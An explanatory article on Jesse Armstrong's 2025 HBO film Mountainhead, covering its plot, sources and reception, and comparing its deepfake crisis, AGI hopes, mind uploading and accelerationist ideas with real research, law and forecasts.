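# Mountainhead (2025): Jesse Armstrong's film about tech billionaires, AGI and deepfakes

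## The story, the characters and the making of the film

*Mountainhead* is a 2025 American satirical comedy drama about four technology moguls who spend a weekend in a Utah mansion while fake videos on one man's platform set off violence around the world. Jesse Armstrong, the British screenwriter who created *Succession*, HBO's series about a family fighting over its media empire, wrote and directed the film. It was his first feature as director. The film runs 109 minutes. HBO broadcast it on 31 May 2025 and streamed it on Max, and Sky showed it in Britain the next day.

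Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is a realistic but fabricated image, recording or video of a person or event, made with AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including death. Deepfakes cause the crisis in the film, and hopes of AGI and a transhuman future are a large part of why the men won't stop it.

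The title is the name of the house and a joke about *The Fountainhead*, Ayn Rand's 1943 novel about an architect who dynamites his own building because others have altered the design. One guest dismisses the house's decor as "Ayn Bland". Rand championed self-interest and unregulated capitalism, and she has many admirers in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2025) reads the novel as teaching that disruption matters more than the consequences of breaking things. This reading probably explains the book's appeal to founders better than it describes the book.

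### The four men

Venis Parish (Cory Michael Smith) is the richest man in the world. He owns Traam, a social media platform with four billion users, and just before the weekend he gave them tools for making convincing fake videos. He wants to buy Jeff's company because its software could tell the fakes from real footage, which would let him keep the tools running. Withdrawing them would cost him billions and look like an admission of fault. He also longs to leave Earth. In Hypebeast's *Welcome to ‘Mountainhead’*, Smith described such men as "stunted in adolescence".

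That company is Bilter, owned by Jeff Abredazi (Ramy Youssef), who calls its detection system a "filter for nightmares". He is the only one of the four who seems much troubled by the deaths, but every new atrocity makes Bilter worth more, and he doesn't want Venis to take it over. Armstrong sees Jeff's relationship with Venis as the centre of the film. In an NPR interview published by Michigan Public, *'Succession' creator's new moguls are tech gods gazing down from 'Mountainhead'*, he said that on one level Jeff is "the worst" of them, because he could help to stop the killing but holds back. Armstrong left open whether Jeff has good reason to distrust Venis.

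Randall Garrett (Steve Carell), whom the others call "Papa Bear", is an older venture capitalist and was Venis's first investor. He has incurable cancer but has decided not to believe the diagnosis. He hopes to survive through uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. Linda Holmes writes in Michigan Public's *'Mountainhead' skewers the tech elite* (2025) that he "believes immortality is five years away and can't boil an egg." He therefore sees anything that slows Venis down as a threat to his life. He is also touchy about rank, and Jeff's fortune is catching up with his.

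The host, Hugo Van Yalk (Jason Schwartzman), has only $521 million, and his friends call him "Souper", short for "soup kitchen". He owns a meditation app called Slowzo, which he pitches as "a lifestyle super-app" (World Socialist Web Site, 2025). He wants the others to invest in it so that he can become a billionaire. He dreads being humiliated in front of them, but it happens fairly often.

### The plot

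The film opens in the back of a large car, where Venis and his staff are chuckling over the single misspelled expletive he posted to launch the new tools. He, Jeff and Randall are on their way to Souper's new house. The four old friends, who call themselves the Brewsters, are supposed to be there only for poker and company, but all of them have brought business too. Reports of riots and killings are already arriving on their phones. Jeff blames Venis, and the others press Jeff to sell Bilter, but he refuses.

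They go up a mountain by snowmobile and on foot. Paste's *In Mountainhead, Jesse Armstrong Asks If We Can Ever Truly Relate* describes a ritual at the top in which each man writes his net worth on his bare chest in red lipstick. Venis is the richest, followed by Randall, Jeff and Souper.

By the time they get back to the house, the news is much worse. Carnegie Council's *Ethics on Film* (2025) lists ethnic violence in India and Armenia, shootings over petty disagreements in the American Midwest, and the assassination of the mayor of Paris. Bilter's shares surge, Jeff overtakes Randall in the ranking, and Randall loses his temper over a swap of hats meant to mark the change. Venis then joins a call with the unnamed president of the United States, who wants the tools withdrawn or at least limited. Venis refuses to do either. Randall is annoyed that he is not on the call.

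As governments falter, Venis, Randall and Souper begin to talk about replacing a few. Michelle Goldberg quotes some of this talk in *HBO’s ‘Mountainhead,’ From the Creator of ‘Succession,’ a Delicious Satire*, her New York Times column reprinted by Portside. They start with "a couple of failing nations", which Randall would turn into network states, new countries that begin as online communities and often run on cryptocurrency. Venis soon asks whether they should "coup out the U.S." They start to act on the idea when Randall puts Souper on a video call with an Argentine power-broker. During the night the taps run dry, and Souper leads everyone to his bunker and asks Venis to stop wasting food.

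Jeff, meanwhile, takes Randall aside and proposes that they force Venis out of Traam and work with the US government on the safeguards it wants. Randall thinks the plan would end his own chance of survival, so he tells the other two, and the three of them talk themselves into killing Jeff and taking Bilter.

Their attempts to kill Jeff are inept. According to Sportskeeda, they first try to throw him off a stairwell and then to smother him with a pillow. He flees through the house and hides in the sauna, where they bar the door and prepare to burn him alive with gasoline. From inside, he hurriedly drafts terms that would sign Bilter over to Traam. They agree to let him out once they have settled the details, and he emerges the next morning with the contract signed.

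At an awkward breakfast, nobody apologises, and the three mention that they have lost interest in the coups. Jeff tells Venis privately that he will fight the contract. Venis asks him to redo the deal properly, and Jeff agrees on condition that Randall has no part in it. He adds that he expects Traam to fail even with Bilter's help, and that he will try to push Venis out once he is inside the company. Venis replies that this is what makes it exciting. Randall watches the end of the conversation from a distance and leaves looking dejected. The film ends with Souper, finally a billionaire through the deal, meditating to his own app above the mountains.

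Armstrong had this ending in mind soon after HBO approved the project. In a one-week writers' room, he and his colleagues considered worse things that might happen to Jeff in the sauna, but he kept his original ending. He said in a podcast interview, quoted in Soap Central's *I tried to entertain the different possibilities*, that he wanted the tone of "an accommodation being made".

### Where the characters came from

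The film grew out of a review of Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* that Armstrong wrote for the Times Literary Supplement in 2023, a few months after finishing *Succession*. The book is about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud that November. Bankman-Fried had justified getting rich by appealing to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The Ringer's *The Cringe, Chaotic, and Current World of HBO’s ‘Mountainhead’* quotes the review, in which Armstrong saw material for "a savage satire" in the crypto business but also, for anyone who felt for the young people in it, a tragedy. He was evidently still thinking about this in 2025, when he asked The Ringer's reporter, who had covered the trial, whether part of Bankman-Fried had been sincere.

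Armstrong went on to read Ashlee Vance's biography of Elon Musk and work on Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. He also listened to many podcasts, including Lex Fridman's interviews and *All-In*, a show popular with venture capitalists. One of its hosts, David Sacks, had become the White House's adviser on cryptocurrency by the time the film came out. When Schwartzman asked for something to read, Armstrong sent him a link to a folder that the actor remembered, no doubt with some exaggeration, as containing 50 books, 100 articles and 2,000 hours of podcasts.

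The podcasts mattered most for the dialogue. Armstrong said in the Motion Picture Association's *Peak Performance* that he had been "consciously keen not to do another rich people thing", but he couldn't get the voices out of his head. Fortune's glossary of the film has a representative sample of the language he picked up. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for someone who wants technology to slow down. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The Brewsters shout "First principles!" when they want to reopen a decision. Armstrong invented some of the slang himself, such as "disrupting the blood", which means murder.

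Armstrong built the story on four types (the father, the dynamo, the usurper and the hanger-on) and based each man on several real people. He described the characters to Chow as "Frankenstein monsters with limbs sewn together" in TIME's *The Real Life Tech Execs That Inspired Jesse Armstrong’s Mountainhead*. He declined to discuss particular models, but said that some guesses were in the right area and that the film contained "bits of Andreessen and David Sacks". On BBC radio, he denied having written an attack on Musk and said that people would also find "flavours" of Zuckerberg and Altman, according to RTÉ's *Succession creator says his new film is 'not an Elon Musk hit'*.

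Everything more specific than that is guesswork by journalists, some of it good. Chow compares Venis to Musk for his wealth and interest in space, to Zuckerberg for running a giant platform accused of ignoring harm, and to Altman for arguing that the public should get new tools quickly. Chow and Goldberg both propose Andreessen and Thiel for Randall, while Carnegie Council names only Thiel. They agree less about Jeff. Chow suggests Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, while Carnegie Council suggests Altman or Bankman-Fried. These are very different people, which suggests that Jeff really is a composite, or at least that his position, as a man with scruples who profits from what he deplores, fits many executives.

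Armstrong told the BBC that power interests him more than money, and that *Succession* was about the power of news media while *Mountainhead* is about the power of technology, social media and AI. He told Chow that he had not set out to portray tech leaders or AI as wholly bad, and that AI leaders have themselves voiced the fears in the film. If someone who knows the technology better than anyone puts the chance of human extinction at one in five, he said, that is "legitimately quite unnerving". His comic method is to let the characters follow a premise wherever it leads. As a real example, he gave DOGE, the US government cost-cutting drive led by Musk. He wondered how anyone comes to take HIV drugs away from children, and supposed that they convince themselves each step is logical.

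### From idea to broadcast in about six months

Armstrong had the idea in November 2024. He pitched it to HBO's chief executive, Casey Bloys, in December according to Pickard (2025), in *Peak TV*, or in January according to the Motion Picture Association's article. December seems more likely, because the production approached a designer that month, before it had a script, a location or a cast. Armstrong wrote the script in January and February, some of it in the back of vans while scouting for a house. He eventually asked his colleagues to keep looking without him so that the script would be ready when they found one. Smith and Youssef signed on before he had finished writing.

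The filmmakers chose a private home in a gated part of Deer Valley, Utah, with 21,000 square feet, a bowling alley and a basketball court. Armstrong then adapted the script to use the house's rooms, so Randall does yoga on the basketball court and Venis bowls melons. Much of the crew came from *Succession*, and they shot as they had on the series, quickly and loosely with two cameras, leaving the actors some room to improvise.

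Published accounts differ on how long the shoot lasted. Goldberg gives five weeks and Pickard 22 days, which can both be true, since five weeks can include 22 working days. HBO's announcements support them. Warner Bros. Discovery's *HBO Original Film, Written And Directed By Jesse Armstrong*, from early March, says production starts that month, and its *HBO Original Film MOUNTAINHEAD, Written And Directed By Jesse Armstrong*, from early April, says production finishes that week. Hypebeast's claim that the five weeks also covered editing must be wrong, because Armstrong didn't lock picture and sound until the middle of May. TheWrap's *How HBO’s ‘Mountainhead’ Pulled Off One of the Tightest Edit Turnarounds* gives less than two months for casting, filming and editing, which is also a little short unless it counts only up to the first working print. The editors had under a month to deliver that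 print. The film's code name on the call sheets was "Espresso".

HBO would have let Armstrong work more slowly, but he told Goldberg that he wanted "a feeling of nowness". He explained to Pickard that a year or 18 months now feels like a long time ago, so he wanted audiences to see the film in the same period in which he had written it. He was drafting the script just as several of the men he had been reading about lined up behind Donald Trump's second inauguration. He was also nervous about directing, and preferred to be made to start quickly rather than spend a year reading books on how to do it. In an article of 11 July 2025, Carnegie Council found the film already oddly dated.

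### Audience, scores and awards

*Mountainhead* drew 1.3 million viewers between its Saturday premiere and the following Wednesday, according to Warner Bros. Discovery figures in The Daily Beast's *‘Succession’ Creator’s Newest Project Becomes Most-Watched HBO Original Film*. It was HBO's most-watched original film since *Bad Education* in 2020, so the headline overstates the record. By comparison, the last episode of *Succession* had 2.9 million viewers.

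Critics liked *Mountainhead* much more than the public did. In late November 2026, Rotten Tomatoes listed 73% of 97 critics' reviews as positive, against an audience score of 27% from more than 500 ratings. The critics' percentage counts all favourable reviews, however mild, and their average mark was lower, at 6.4 out of 10. On Metacritic, which weights reviews by outlet, the film scored 66 out of 100 from 31 critics in June 2026.

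*Mountainhead* was nominated for the Emmy for Outstanding Television Movie but lost to *Rebel Ridge*, a Netflix thriller, according to the Television Academy's *Nominees & Winners* page. The Directors Guild nominated Armstrong, and the Critics' Choice Awards nominated Youssef for his supporting role. Smith won the film's one notable award, Outstanding Performance in an Original Film at the Gotham Television Awards, as BroadwayWorld (2026) reported in June.

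## How the deepfake crisis works and how close it is to reality

The disaster in *Mountainhead* begins when Traam launches new "content tools" (quoted by Pickard) that let any of its four billion users make a convincing fake video of an ordinary person. Goldberg, in a column reprinted by Portside, describes people using them to show their enemies committing rapes or desecrating sacred sites. Other people believe the videos and take revenge.

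In India, attackers burn hundreds of people alive in a community centre because of a false story that the victims were about to desecrate religious sites, according to Wenlei Ma's review in The Nightly. There and in Armenia, the fakes inflame old hatreds. In the American Midwest, people are shot over petty disagreements, so in the film fakes can also make a quarrel deadly without much history behind it. The mayor of Paris is assassinated. According to Carnegie Council, the violence eventually reaches nearly every country, and panic buying and stock market crashes follow.

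Meanwhile, real footage stops being useful as evidence. The Brewsters themselves argue about whether a video of a child juggling severed feet is genuine. *Fact-Checker's Take on 'Mountainhead'*, by a journalist at the Indian news site The Quint, also highlights a news report in which community leaders urge people "not to trust online news reports, no matter how convincing they appear". Anyone who follows this sensible advice will also ignore corrections.

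Venis blames the users. In Ma's account, he is frustrated that people in certain "markets" aren't sophisticated enough to spot a fake, and he expects "funny content" to put things right once they are. He thinks an obscene video of Snoopy, for example, could settle the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

### Why nobody in the house stops it

Venis could shut Traam down, but ImpactAlpha's *Mountainhead (2025)* points out that this would be close to accepting blame. Buying Bilter is expensive, but it would let him present the launch as unfinished rather than defective.

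Jeff's position is more awkward, because much of the demand for Bilter would disappear if Venis withdrew the tools. Ma gives the men's fortunes at the start as $220 billion for Venis, $63 billion for Randall and $59 billion for Jeff, so Jeff needs to make only about $4 billion from the crisis to overtake Randall. Jeff admits that he is profiting from the suffering but continues to do so.

Randall, who is counting on Traam's progress to save his life, also sees a business opportunity. "That's why I'm so excited about these atrocities!" he says, in a line Michigan Public quotes. Waiting until morning harms people thousands of miles away, but none of the three.

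Only Jeff has a remedy to offer, which is why Armstrong could call him "the worst". But Armstrong also told NPR in Jeff's defence that he won't "roll the dice" on his friend Venis using Bilter for the good of humanity. Venis's conduct that weekend gives Jeff ample grounds for distrust, and Jeff's later plan to force Venis out and work with the government suggests that the distrust is real. His refusal is also making him richer by the hour, which makes it harder to admire.

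### Convincing video for anyone

Shortly before the premiere, Google unveiled Veo 3, a tool that makes video with sound and dialogue from a written prompt. *Google's Veo 3* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is dated six days before the film came out and records that no harm had yet occurred.

Journalists soon used Google's Veo 3 to make the kind of videos that Traam's users make. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) describes generated clips of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and an election worker shredding ballots. Police in Liverpool had just announced that a driver who ploughed into a crowd there was white, to head off racist rumours. TIME used Veo 3 to generate a similar scene with a Black driver. Google's safeguards blocked a video of a fictional hurricane and generally blocked videos of recognisable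 public figures. These safeguards would not have helped much in the film, where most of the victims are ordinary people.

Veo 3 was still some way short of Traam. It cost $249 a month, its clips lasted no more than eight seconds, and TIME found noticeable mistakes in every fake it made with the tool. Patient users could get around the length limit by editing clips together. The internet researcher Henk van Ess made a newsreel this way about an invented small-town scandal, and wrote on Substack that it had taken him 28 minutes.

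By November 2026 these limits had loosened. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a newsletter's summary of another site's ranking, gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length and describes sound as a basic expectation. It also ranks at least one open-weights model in the top three for quality. Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it on their own machines, so no company can withdraw it afterwards. The film is now too optimistic in this respect, because its president knows whom to contact about the deepfakes.

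Fakers can also use still images instead of video. 404 Media's *Google Earth's New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* describes a feature that let users add a fake nuclear plant to a satellite image of Iran by typing one sentence. Investigators normally use Google Earth to check claims about wars and disasters.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested how well people can spot AI-generated video. Its 87 participants watched 36 silent clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right 43% of the time on clips that Veo 3 had made from text, although there were only six of these, and 79% of the time on clips that a different company's model had animated from a still image. Since each technique used its own model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the technique from the quality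 of the model.

A larger test came closer to the film's subject. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a text prompt, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. Twenty reviewers then judged the real and fake clips without knowing where they came from. They recognised the fakes in 60% of judgments and took them for real in 34%. Results varied a lot by generator, and reviewers took fakes from Seedance 2.0, the most deceptive, for real in 52% of judgments.

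Current fakes fool a large minority of careful viewers, and sometimes a majority. That is enough for the film's scenario, because a mob can form even if some people aren't fooled. People scrolling through a feed may also be fooled more often than people in an experiment, who know that some of the clips are fake.

A 2026 study casts doubt on Venis's complaint about unsophisticated users. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on videos of everyday scenes and found 62.5% accuracy. On average, participants predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those with higher AI literacy scores and those who used AI tools more were more overconfident. Participants who were too certain of their individual judgments were also more willing to share the videos. These links are correlations, and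 the videos showed scenes like cooking and melting glaciers, but the results suggest that experience with AI would not by itself have protected Traam's users.

### From fakes to killings

Believing a fake is still very different from killing someone over it. Goldberg defends the premise by pointing to Myanmar, where Facebook posts accusing Muslims of rape helped to fuel a genocide. The film features the same accusation and the same kind of platform. But the posts in Myanmar had their effect years before anyone could generate convincing video from a prompt, and the country's army carried out much of the killing. The precedent is good evidence that lies on social media can contribute to mass violence, but it offers little evidence of how much violence better fakes would add.

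Other cases have the same difficulty. In the summer of 2024, according to TIME, false reports that a knife attacker in England was an undocumented Muslim migrant set off riots in several cities. That August, according to The Quint, members of a Hindu nationalist group destroyed the homes of Indian Muslims in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, claiming that the residents were infiltrators from Bangladesh, although the police had already explained that they were not. People looking for a pretext will evidently accept a weak one, sometimes even after the authorities have corrected it.

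The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was closer to the film's scenario, with AI fakes circulating on both sides. The Quint debunked eight AI-generated images and videos about India's military operation. One showed a burning Indian fighter jet and carried Meta's AI watermark. Another showed Pakistan's prime minister admitting to a retreat, and a rival set showed Indian leaders apologising for a defeat. Someone cloned an Indian colonel's voice and laid it over a genuine briefing so that she appeared to say, "I am a Muslim, but not a terrorist."

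These fakes appeared after the fighting had started, and The Quint does not trace any killing to them. The eight fakes are only those that one newsroom checked, so we can't use that count to estimate how many were circulating. Indian news organisations also spread many falsehoods during the same days without using AI.

A direct link would be hard to prove even if it existed, because a researcher would have to show that the attackers had seen a particular fake and would not have attacked without it. Effects on elections are also hard to prove. TIME's ballot-shredding clip shows that such a video is easy to make, but not how many votes it would change. The film's chain of events is most believable when a fake accusation reaches people who already fear each other. The speed and reach of the events are the least believable part, because dozens of countries would have to fall into crisis at about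 the same time.

The film's other claim, that people stop believing real footage, is better supported. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) gives the example of Tesla's lawyers, who raised the possibility of deepfakes when trying to walk back overblown claims by the company's chief executive.

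Viewers can also mistake real footage for AI through honest confusion. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a genuine video about attacks on Iran, some viewers mistook a fold of skin on his right hand for a sixth finger and took it as a sign of AI. Scroll.in reports that rumours of his assassination followed. TIME describes a post with 2.4 million views that accused a journalist of sharing an AI-generated video of an aid site in Gaza. A BBC journalist later confirmed that the video was authentic. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, reviewers labelled real crisis footage as AI-generated in 23% of judgments.

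### Could Bilter exist?

The film never explains how Bilter tells real from fake. No existing tool does this reliably. The Quint got a 99.9% confidence score from one detector for the fake of Pakistan's prime minister. But when its journalists submitted a fake security-camera video of a man escaping a lion, several tools ruled out AI generation.

Liang and colleagues ran a much more systematic test on their crisis videos. They used a standard measure, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, on which guessing scores 50%. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier test sets, but they averaged between 44% and 57% against the nine new generators.

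The researchers then selected 633 fakes that all five assigned reviewers had judged to be real. When set to flag only 5% of real clips, the conventional detectors caught 4.4% of these fakes on average, slightly fewer than random flagging would have caught. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, caught about a third. A specialised detector called Skyra did better, but its accuracy fell from over 70% to 54% when the researchers replaced the timestamps in its prompt with frame numbers. It had apparently relied on the timestamps more than the images.

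Detection gets worse when videos are shared. To imitate reposting, the team compressed the clips again, halved their resolution, cut the frame rate and added a fake news badge. The share of fakes that the specialised detectors caught fell from 46% to 1.4%. The team made all these fakes itself rather than collecting them from social media, so the figures may not carry over exactly to fakes in circulation. Even so, the detectors performed far worse than Jeff's product does in the film.

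Bilter would have to be almost perfect to be useful to Traam. If users uploaded 100 million videos a day, a million of them fake, and Bilter correctly classified 99% of both the real and the fake ones, it would catch 990,000 fakes but also flag 990,000 real videos. Half of its warnings would be false. It also would not catch a genuine video with a false caption.

Watermarks avoid some of these problems because the generator marks its own output. Google puts an invisible mark called SynthID in every Veo 3 video, and it added a visible one after TIME showed it the fakes. The visible mark is small and easy to crop out, and people may not notice it even when it's left in. 404 Media found a clip about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington that had 146,000 views, with Veo's watermark in the corner. It had to scroll past many grateful comments to find one saying the clip was fake.

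A watermark also identifies only the output of tools that add one, and someone running an open-weights model can leave it out. Provenance labels, which record a file's origin, can help show that a video is genuine. But a missing label doesn't mean a video is fake, since most genuine videos don't have one.

Venis's need for Bilter is therefore a little puzzling, because his own tools produced the fakes and he could have had them mark every video from the start. Marking wouldn't have made every fake detectable, but it would have cost less than buying Bilter from Jeff.

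### What the law would reach

The film's president can only ask Venis for restraint, and the request fails. In the week of the premiere, American politics was shifting in favor of tech billionaires like Venis. Goldberg noted that the House of Representatives had just passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, although the Senate later removed the moratorium.

Lawmakers have acted most firmly against sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025, makes it a crime to publish deepfake pornography of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove it. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

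These laws might cover some of the rape videos on Traam, if the videos were explicit enough and showed a real person. But the American law gives platforms 48 hours to act on a complaint, and in the film most of the damage happens overnight. Neither law would cover a fake of someone desecrating a temple, or one that sets off panic buying. The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, but it doesn't cover private individuals settling scores, who do most of the harm in the film.

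Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told TIME in 2025 that the only effective way to keep deepfake videos from spreading misinformation was to restrict access to the generators and make them meet safety requirements by law. Such rules would have applied to Venis before he launched anything, but they would be much harder to enforce against the open-weights models that people have since downloaded.

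## AGI, uploading and accelerationism in the characters' reasoning

The Brewsters defend their conduct with a theory of history. They think AI is about to transform human life, so anyone who delays it does more harm than the riots. In *Jesse Armstrong’s Mountainhead*, Walsh (2025) quotes Randall's "essentially Hegelian" version, in which everything is always cool "so long as you get there". The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel did find a rational pattern in history's slaughter, but he thought philosophers could recognise it only afterwards, whereas the Brewsters think they can see it as events unfold.

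Each of their beliefs has real advocates, some of them distinguished. These advocates disagree with one another much more than the film suggests.

### AGI and p(doom)

According to Carnegie Council, the men believe that AGI and a transhuman future could be five years away, but only if they are in charge. The hope goes back to an argument published in 1965 by the British mathematician I. J. Good, that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition the Brewsters leave out.

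P(doom) is largely an estimate of what happens if that condition fails. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MacLellan (2025), in *From ‘chunky numbers’ to ‘Decel’*, describes p(doom) as an inside joke among the AI-literate, and the Brewsters use it in roughly that way. The film also shows a different danger, since Traam does its damage without anything like AGI and no machine disobeys anyone.

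Five years is within the range of real forecasts for AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said for years that there is at least an even chance of "minimal AGI", which would match a typical person at mental tasks, by 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

AI researchers have been more cautious. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Some of the gap exists because this milestone is harder than Legg's, and the researchers answered before much of the recent progress. Laboratory leaders also see models that outsiders don't, but they have a commercial interest in promoting their companies.

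### Uploading

Randall wants uploading for medical reasons. When a doctor gives him his diagnosis, he complains that nobody can fix "one tiny little piece of gristle" in him (Coyle, *‘Succession’ Creator Goes After Tech Oligarchs in Delicious Satire, ‘Mountainhead’*). Venis promises that Randall will be the first person he uploads (The National, 2025). His best case for uploading him is five years (In Review Online).

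*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, describes how uploading might work. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one. Software would trace the neurons and their connections through the images and infer how they behave, and a computer would run the resulting model. The plan assumes that a mind depends on the pattern of activity in a brain and could survive in a different material.

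Researchers have traced the wiring of small brains. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

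A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do, including how their connections change with experience. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simplified simulation of the fly's brain that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. It was a useful model of fly brains in general, but it didn't preserve any particular fly's memories.

Venis's date is therefore much less credible for uploading than for AGI. Even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and well-known optimist, gave the end of the 2030s as his conservative estimate for uploading in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Believers can reply that AGI would do decades of neuroscience in a few years. Nobody can rule this out, but Randall doesn't have long to live, and he would need AGI first and then uploading.

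MacLellan mentions Nectome, a real start-up that reportedly has a waiting list. The company works on preserving brains in the hope that someone can recover their contents later, so it can offer to store a dying man's brain but can't tell him when its contents might be recovered.

Even a perfect upload might not save Randall. If the scan left his body intact, he would still die of cancer while a copy lived on. Some philosophers would count that as survival, or as good enough, while others would consider the copy a different person.

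The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. That is a larger ambition than Randall's, who is mainly concerned with his own survival. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) notes that Peter Thiel demurred when a New York Times interviewer asked him whether the human race should endure.

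### Accelerationists and "decels"

According to Doux Reviews' *Movie Review*, Jeff is called a "decel" for suggesting that he and the others needn't give up nation-states and human bodies right away. Randall tells Venis that Jeff "wants to stop a new world from being born". The insult is also used outside the film, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* predicts that merely criticising the manifesto will draw it.

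Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible and think that restraint does more harm than good. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that AI could prevent many common causes of death. He writes that any slowing of AI will therefore lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He also lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a long campaign against technology, a complaint Venis could have made to the president.

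He would have had more trouble using Andreessen's manifesto to justify the rest of the weekend. Andreessen says his enemies are "not bad people" and proposes to win them over by explaining things to them. Andreessen also rejects utopias, central planning and "playing God".

The film turns Andreessen's argument into a reason to kill Jeff by taking his metaphor literally. If delaying AI is murder, then Jeff is a mass murderer and killing him is defence of others. Andreessen doesn't draw this conclusion, although the word "murder" makes it easier to draw. His argument also equates failing to develop a cure with killing the patient, which most people and legal systems don't do, and it leaves out any deaths that faster AI might cause.

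Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a stranger doctrine. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He later turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this process. They say people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along. But even if physics favours an outcome, it doesn't follow that the outcome is good.

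Randall would find little comfort in the notes, because Jezos and bayeslord want more intelligence in the universe whether or not it includes his. They have no particular allegiance to biological life and consider it parochial to insist on keeping the human form. In a comment under the post, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe has other uses for her nutrients.

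Not everyone who uses the label goes this far. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor describes most supporters as apolitical people who like new technology and believe a rogue AI is so unlikely that the expected deaths are far fewer than the lives saved. Another replies that many of them, including Jezos, seem more interested in AI as humanity's successor.

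### From network states to coups

Wenlei Ma's review describes the men planning their new world over a Risk board. Walsh quotes their proposal for a "rolling swap out to crypto-network states", with Argentina, Venezuela and Cuba as candidates. They consider a coup in Argentina and suggest Souper to run the country. Souper couldn't manage a coffee chain, but they reassure themselves that "running Paraguay is easier than launching into a mature market". According to Cracked's *If You Didn’t Know Billionaires Are Bad*, they bring up the United States when they wonder whether they could "scale this up".

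The investor Balaji Srinivasan developed the idea of a network state, which he calls a "peaceful, reproducible process" in his essay *The Network State*. A founder gathers an online community around a shared purpose and gives it a cryptocurrency. Members then pool their money to buy scattered pieces of land. According to the website of his 2022 book of the same name, the last step is diplomatic recognition by existing countries.

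Srinivasan wants a state that people join voluntarily and can leave when they like. He says one can acquire such a state but not conquer it. The Brewsters keep his cryptocurrency but not his requirement of consent, since nobody has asked the Argentines whether they agree.

The characters are closer to Srinivasan on the final aim. The Week's *Network states* cites a New York Times account in which he expects the new hubs to compete with nation-states and eventually replace them. He also imagines founders selling a network state, including its citizens' logins, as they might sell a social media company.

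### The argument for killing Jeff

When Randall first suggests "a plan to kill Jeff", Souper objects. Randall answers that killing Jeff is "just a placeholder", which in business planning means a stopgap until someone finds the real answer. Calling it that lets Randall propose a murder without having to defend it. It also leaves the others to find something better, and when they don't, killing Jeff remains the plan.

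They then test it by "first principles". MacLellan quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's sensible account of this method, which is to set custom aside, return to basic beliefs and keep asking, "Couldn’t we do it this other way instead?" The result depends on which beliefs count as basic, and the three men keep Venis's delivery date but set aside the rule against murder.

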